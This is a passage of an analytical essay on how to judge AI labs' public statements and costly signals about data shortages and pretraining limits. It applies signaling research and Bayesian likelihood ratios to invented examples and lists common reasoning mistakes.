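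| Reducible costs | Now | They recover it by following through | A company builds thousands of simulated offices for reinforcement learning, which pay off only if it trains on them |

Real cases are often mixtures. Scanned books are a sunk cost, but they also pay off if the company trains on them.

A sacrifice is evidence for a claim only if people for whom the claim is false would be less willing to make it. A rich company can afford many misleading gestures. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, so a data purchase of $10 million would have been about 0.14% of that. The penalty for breaking a promise, which is what makes a "tied hands" signal credible, can also turn out to be small. OpenAI pledged computing power to its superalignment team, and the main penalty for falling short seems to have been bad publicity.

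In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested such signals by asking 1,707 American adults whether a country that had threatened war over some territory would carry out its threat. The threat's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was "extremely costly". For tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, people found the threat more believable at a cost of 10 than at 0, but not at a cost of 2. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even at 2.

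These results show what people believe, which may differ from what they should believe. Quek also describes his earlier experiment, in which participants were more likely to pay a sunk cost when they were determined to fight. The signal was therefore informative, but the people who received it were no more likely to give way. By contrast, *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment in which tied hands and sunk costs both affected how members of Israel's parliament and the public judged resolve. Nobody in these studies was judging an AI company, so the findings are only a rough guide.

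Companies also send signals unintentionally. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that anything a developer visibly does or avoids doing can carry information, and that one should ask how hard the signal is to fake. Moving half of the pretraining researchers onto data-efficient training is much harder to fake than a blog post about it, because the company loses the researchers' other work.

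Some announcements are believable even without a penalty for lying. Farrell and Rabin suggest testing a stated plan by asking whether the speaker would want people to believe it only if it were true, and whether being believed would give the speaker a reason to carry it out.

Suppose a company tells its suppliers that it will buy a huge number of coding tasks next year. If the suppliers believe it, they hire programmers and the tasks get cheaper, which gives the company more reason to buy. But the company would have reason to make the same announcement even if it hadn't decided whether to buy any tasks, because it would still like cheap ones to be available. Suppliers should therefore give the announcement some weight but ask for a deposit before they hire anyone.

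### What speakers stand to gain

Farrell and Rabin think listeners normally start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" A lab leader might have reasons to want people to think that data will limit scaling, or that it won't.

| Speaker | Reasons to say data is plentiful or scaling still works | Reasons to say data is short or the old method is finished |
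|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a large lab | To raise money for bigger runs and attract staff and customers | To excuse a disappointing model, or to argue for a right to train on copyrighted work |
| Head of pretraining | To protect the budget for pretraining | To get more money for data, or to make the team's gains look more impressive |
| Founder of a new lab | To raise money for a large run of its own | To persuade investors that the big labs' lead matters less |
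| Seller of data or data tools | To claim that its product has solved the problem | To raise prices |
| Outside critic | To keep good relations with the labs | To be proved right about earlier predictions |

Speakers have so many possible motives that a reader can explain away almost any statement. A motive should therefore change the weight a statement gets only if it would have led the speaker to make the statement even if the statement were false.

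Ilya Sutskever's declaration of "peak data" is hard to weigh. He made it six months after starting a company with far less computing power than OpenAI. A small newcomer would have little chance if pretraining on ever more text were still the best way forward, so he needed investors and recruits to believe that it no longer was.

But the belief may have come before the motive. A researcher who concludes that a method is nearly exhausted has a good reason to start a company that tries another. We can check what he said before he had a company to promote. In March 2023, while still at OpenAI, he already expected data to run out at some point. That suggests he didn't invent the argument for his investors, though he may have stated it more dramatically because of them.

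A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is better evidence, since the speaker has less reason to make it if it's false. The GPT-4.5 team's remark that data had limited some of its work is only a mild example. It did little to promote the model, but a team would rather blame a shortage of data than its own mistakes.

### Bias, secrecy and deceit

A lab leader's misleading statement can easily be sincere, though people often argue about whether the leader is lying. Researchers who expect scaling to work are more likely to join a company that bets on it. Once there, they spend their days with colleagues who agree, and they see every improvement close up. Rosenstock points out that people who treat every misleading signal as deliberate can't question what a signal means without accusing someone of bad faith.

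Whether an executive is biased or dishonest may make no difference to a listener's estimate. If he would say "there are no walls" whether or not it was true, the statement carries no information, even if he believes it. The distinction does affect what to ask next. A sincere optimist will often give figures that count against his claim if an interviewer asks how much the last training run improved on the one before. A liar may make up the figures, so the listener needs a source the executive doesn't control.

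Secrecy is a separate problem, because an employee with a confidentiality agreement may know the answer and have no wish to mislead anyone, but be unable to share it. Asking more insistently is unlikely to help, so an outsider is better off looking at what the company buys or builds.

### Putting numbers on a statement

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine all this:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

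The prior odds are how likely a claim seemed before the statement, and the posterior odds are how likely it seems afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged.

Take an invented company and the claim that it treats data as a main limit on its pretraining. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. The chief executive then denies that data is a problem. He would probably deny it in any case, because investors are listening, but he'd be a bit more careful if his own staff could contradict him. Say the probability of a denial is 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it's false:

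$$1\times\frac{0.7}{0.9}\approx 0.78 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.78}{1+0.78}\approx 44\%$$

The denial lowers the estimate by only six percentage points.

Later, members of the training team say in an interview that they were short of data. Teams seldom admit this, so the reader gives it a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true. If the claim is false, they might still say it as an excuse or in a badly worded answer, with a probability of 0.05:

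$$0.78\times\frac{0.3}{0.05}\approx 4.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{4.7}{1+4.7}\approx 82\%$$

The team's admission moves the estimate much more than the executive's denial, even if engineers are no more honest than executives. The reader expected the denial whether or not it was true, but would have been surprised by the admission if it were false.

When a speaker nearly always gives the same answer, the exceptions are the most informative part of the record. If the executive denies the claim 70% of the time when it's true and 90% when it's false, he fails to deny it 30% and 10% of the time, respectively. Avoiding a direct question about it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

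Ideally, the probabilities would come from a track record, but none exists. Compiling one would mean collecting hundreds of statements by comparable people and checking how many were true.

So the numbers are guesses, but some ways of guessing are better than others. One good way is to imagine 100 companies that are short of data and 100 that aren't, then estimate how many in each group would have a training team that publicly says the company is short. It helps to do this before hearing the statement, or to have several people do it separately and compare their answers.

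The result depends heavily on the smallest number, the probability of a false admission. If it is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the ratio falls from 6 to 2 and the final estimate falls from 82% to 61%. If it is 0.02, the ratio is 15 and the estimate is 92%. Hardly anyone can tell from experience whether something happens 2% or 5% of the time, because they have seen so few cases. The prior matters too, as the table shows. Each figure includes the executive's denial.

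| Estimate before either statement | Admission with a ratio of 2 | Ratio of 6 | Ratio of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| 50% | 61% | 82% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% | 98% |

A reader who reports "82%" without this range claims far more precision than the method can give. The calculation is still worth doing because readers have to state what they think the speaker would have said if the claim were false. Two readers who disagree about a statement can then see whether they disagree about the speaker or started with different priors.

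The same formula applies to actions that require a company to give something up. Suppose a company announces that it cares about data efficiency. If the probability of that announcement is 0.8 when data is a main limit and 0.6 when it isn't, the ratio is only 1.3. If the company moves half of its pretraining researchers onto the problem, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.04, for a ratio of 5. Moving the researchers is less likely than making the announcement in both cases, but the drop is proportionally larger when data isn't a main limit.

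A statement should move an estimate of a broader claim less than an estimate of the claim it directly addresses. Suppose a reader puts the probability that gains from pretraining are slowing across the industry at 70% if this company is short of data and 50% if it isn't. If the statement raises the reader's estimate that the company is short of data from 50% to 82%, the estimate for the industry rises only from 60% to 66%. Headlines about a "data wall" often present one team's remark about one model as if it settled the question for the whole industry.

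### Common mistakes

An easy mistake is to count the same evidence several times. Suppose five websites report the training team's admission. A reader who gives each report a ratio of 6 multiplies the odds by $6^5 = 7{,}776$ and becomes more than 99.9% sure. But the websites would have published the quotation whether or not the team was right, so four of the five reports add no evidence and the estimate should stay at 82%.

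A second person's agreement is harder to judge. If another member of the same team repeats the admission, they have probably seen the same results and may be using wording the team agreed on. Once the first person has spoken, the second might agree with a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it's false, which would raise an estimate of 82% to 86%. A similar admission from a rival company's supplier, who has seen different evidence and has different interests, could raise it much more.

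A company would keep quiet whether or not it had made a secret breakthrough, though people also treat silence as proof that it has. One that has found a way round the shortage of text wouldn't want rivals to copy it, and one that hasn't wouldn't want to worry investors. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar case, in which an employee knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She can get a better-paid job as a manager if she keeps this to herself, so she stays quiet whichever task it is, and her employer can't learn the answer from her silence.

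Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that a company has made such a breakthrough. If the company would have a 99% chance of saying nothing if it had made one, and a 95% chance if it hadn't, its silence raises the estimate to 2.1%.

A lab's silence is stronger evidence of bad news when labs could easily prove good news and have no reason to hide it. If every lab in that position could publish an audited figure for how much its last pretraining run had improved its model, the lab with the best figure would do so. The second-best would then publish to avoid looking worse than it was, and so on, until people could reasonably assume that any lab still silent had a bad figure. This doesn't happen in AI because labs also have reason to hide good figures from competitors.

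It is just as easy to read too much into vague statements. In the Claude 4 system card, quoted by Stanford CRFM, Anthropic lists "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among its sources. That could mean a few thousand test questions or trillions of tokens of synthetic text. Most companies list similar sources, so the phrase is not evidence of a special method. In Crawford and Sobel's model, even a fairly honest speaker will be vague if listeners have reason to discount anything more exact.

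The opposite mistake is to treat a self-serving claim as evidence that the claim is false. If an executive would say that data is plentiful whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not move. Many people lower it instead, which would be right only if the executive were more likely to make the claim when it was false. This can happen, for example when a company starts issuing reassurances only after a training run has gone badly, but assuming it in a particular case requires separate evidence.

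A speaker's motive also has no bearing on the parts of a statement that others can check. Altman had strong commercial reasons to promise GPT-5 within months, and OpenAI did release it within months. If a company that sells synthetic data publishes an experiment with a strong baseline and equal compute on both sides, another lab can repeat it, and the result deserves as much weight as it would from a university. A real error in a company's chart likewise deserves the same weight whoever finds it, including a critic who has predicted the end of scaling for years.
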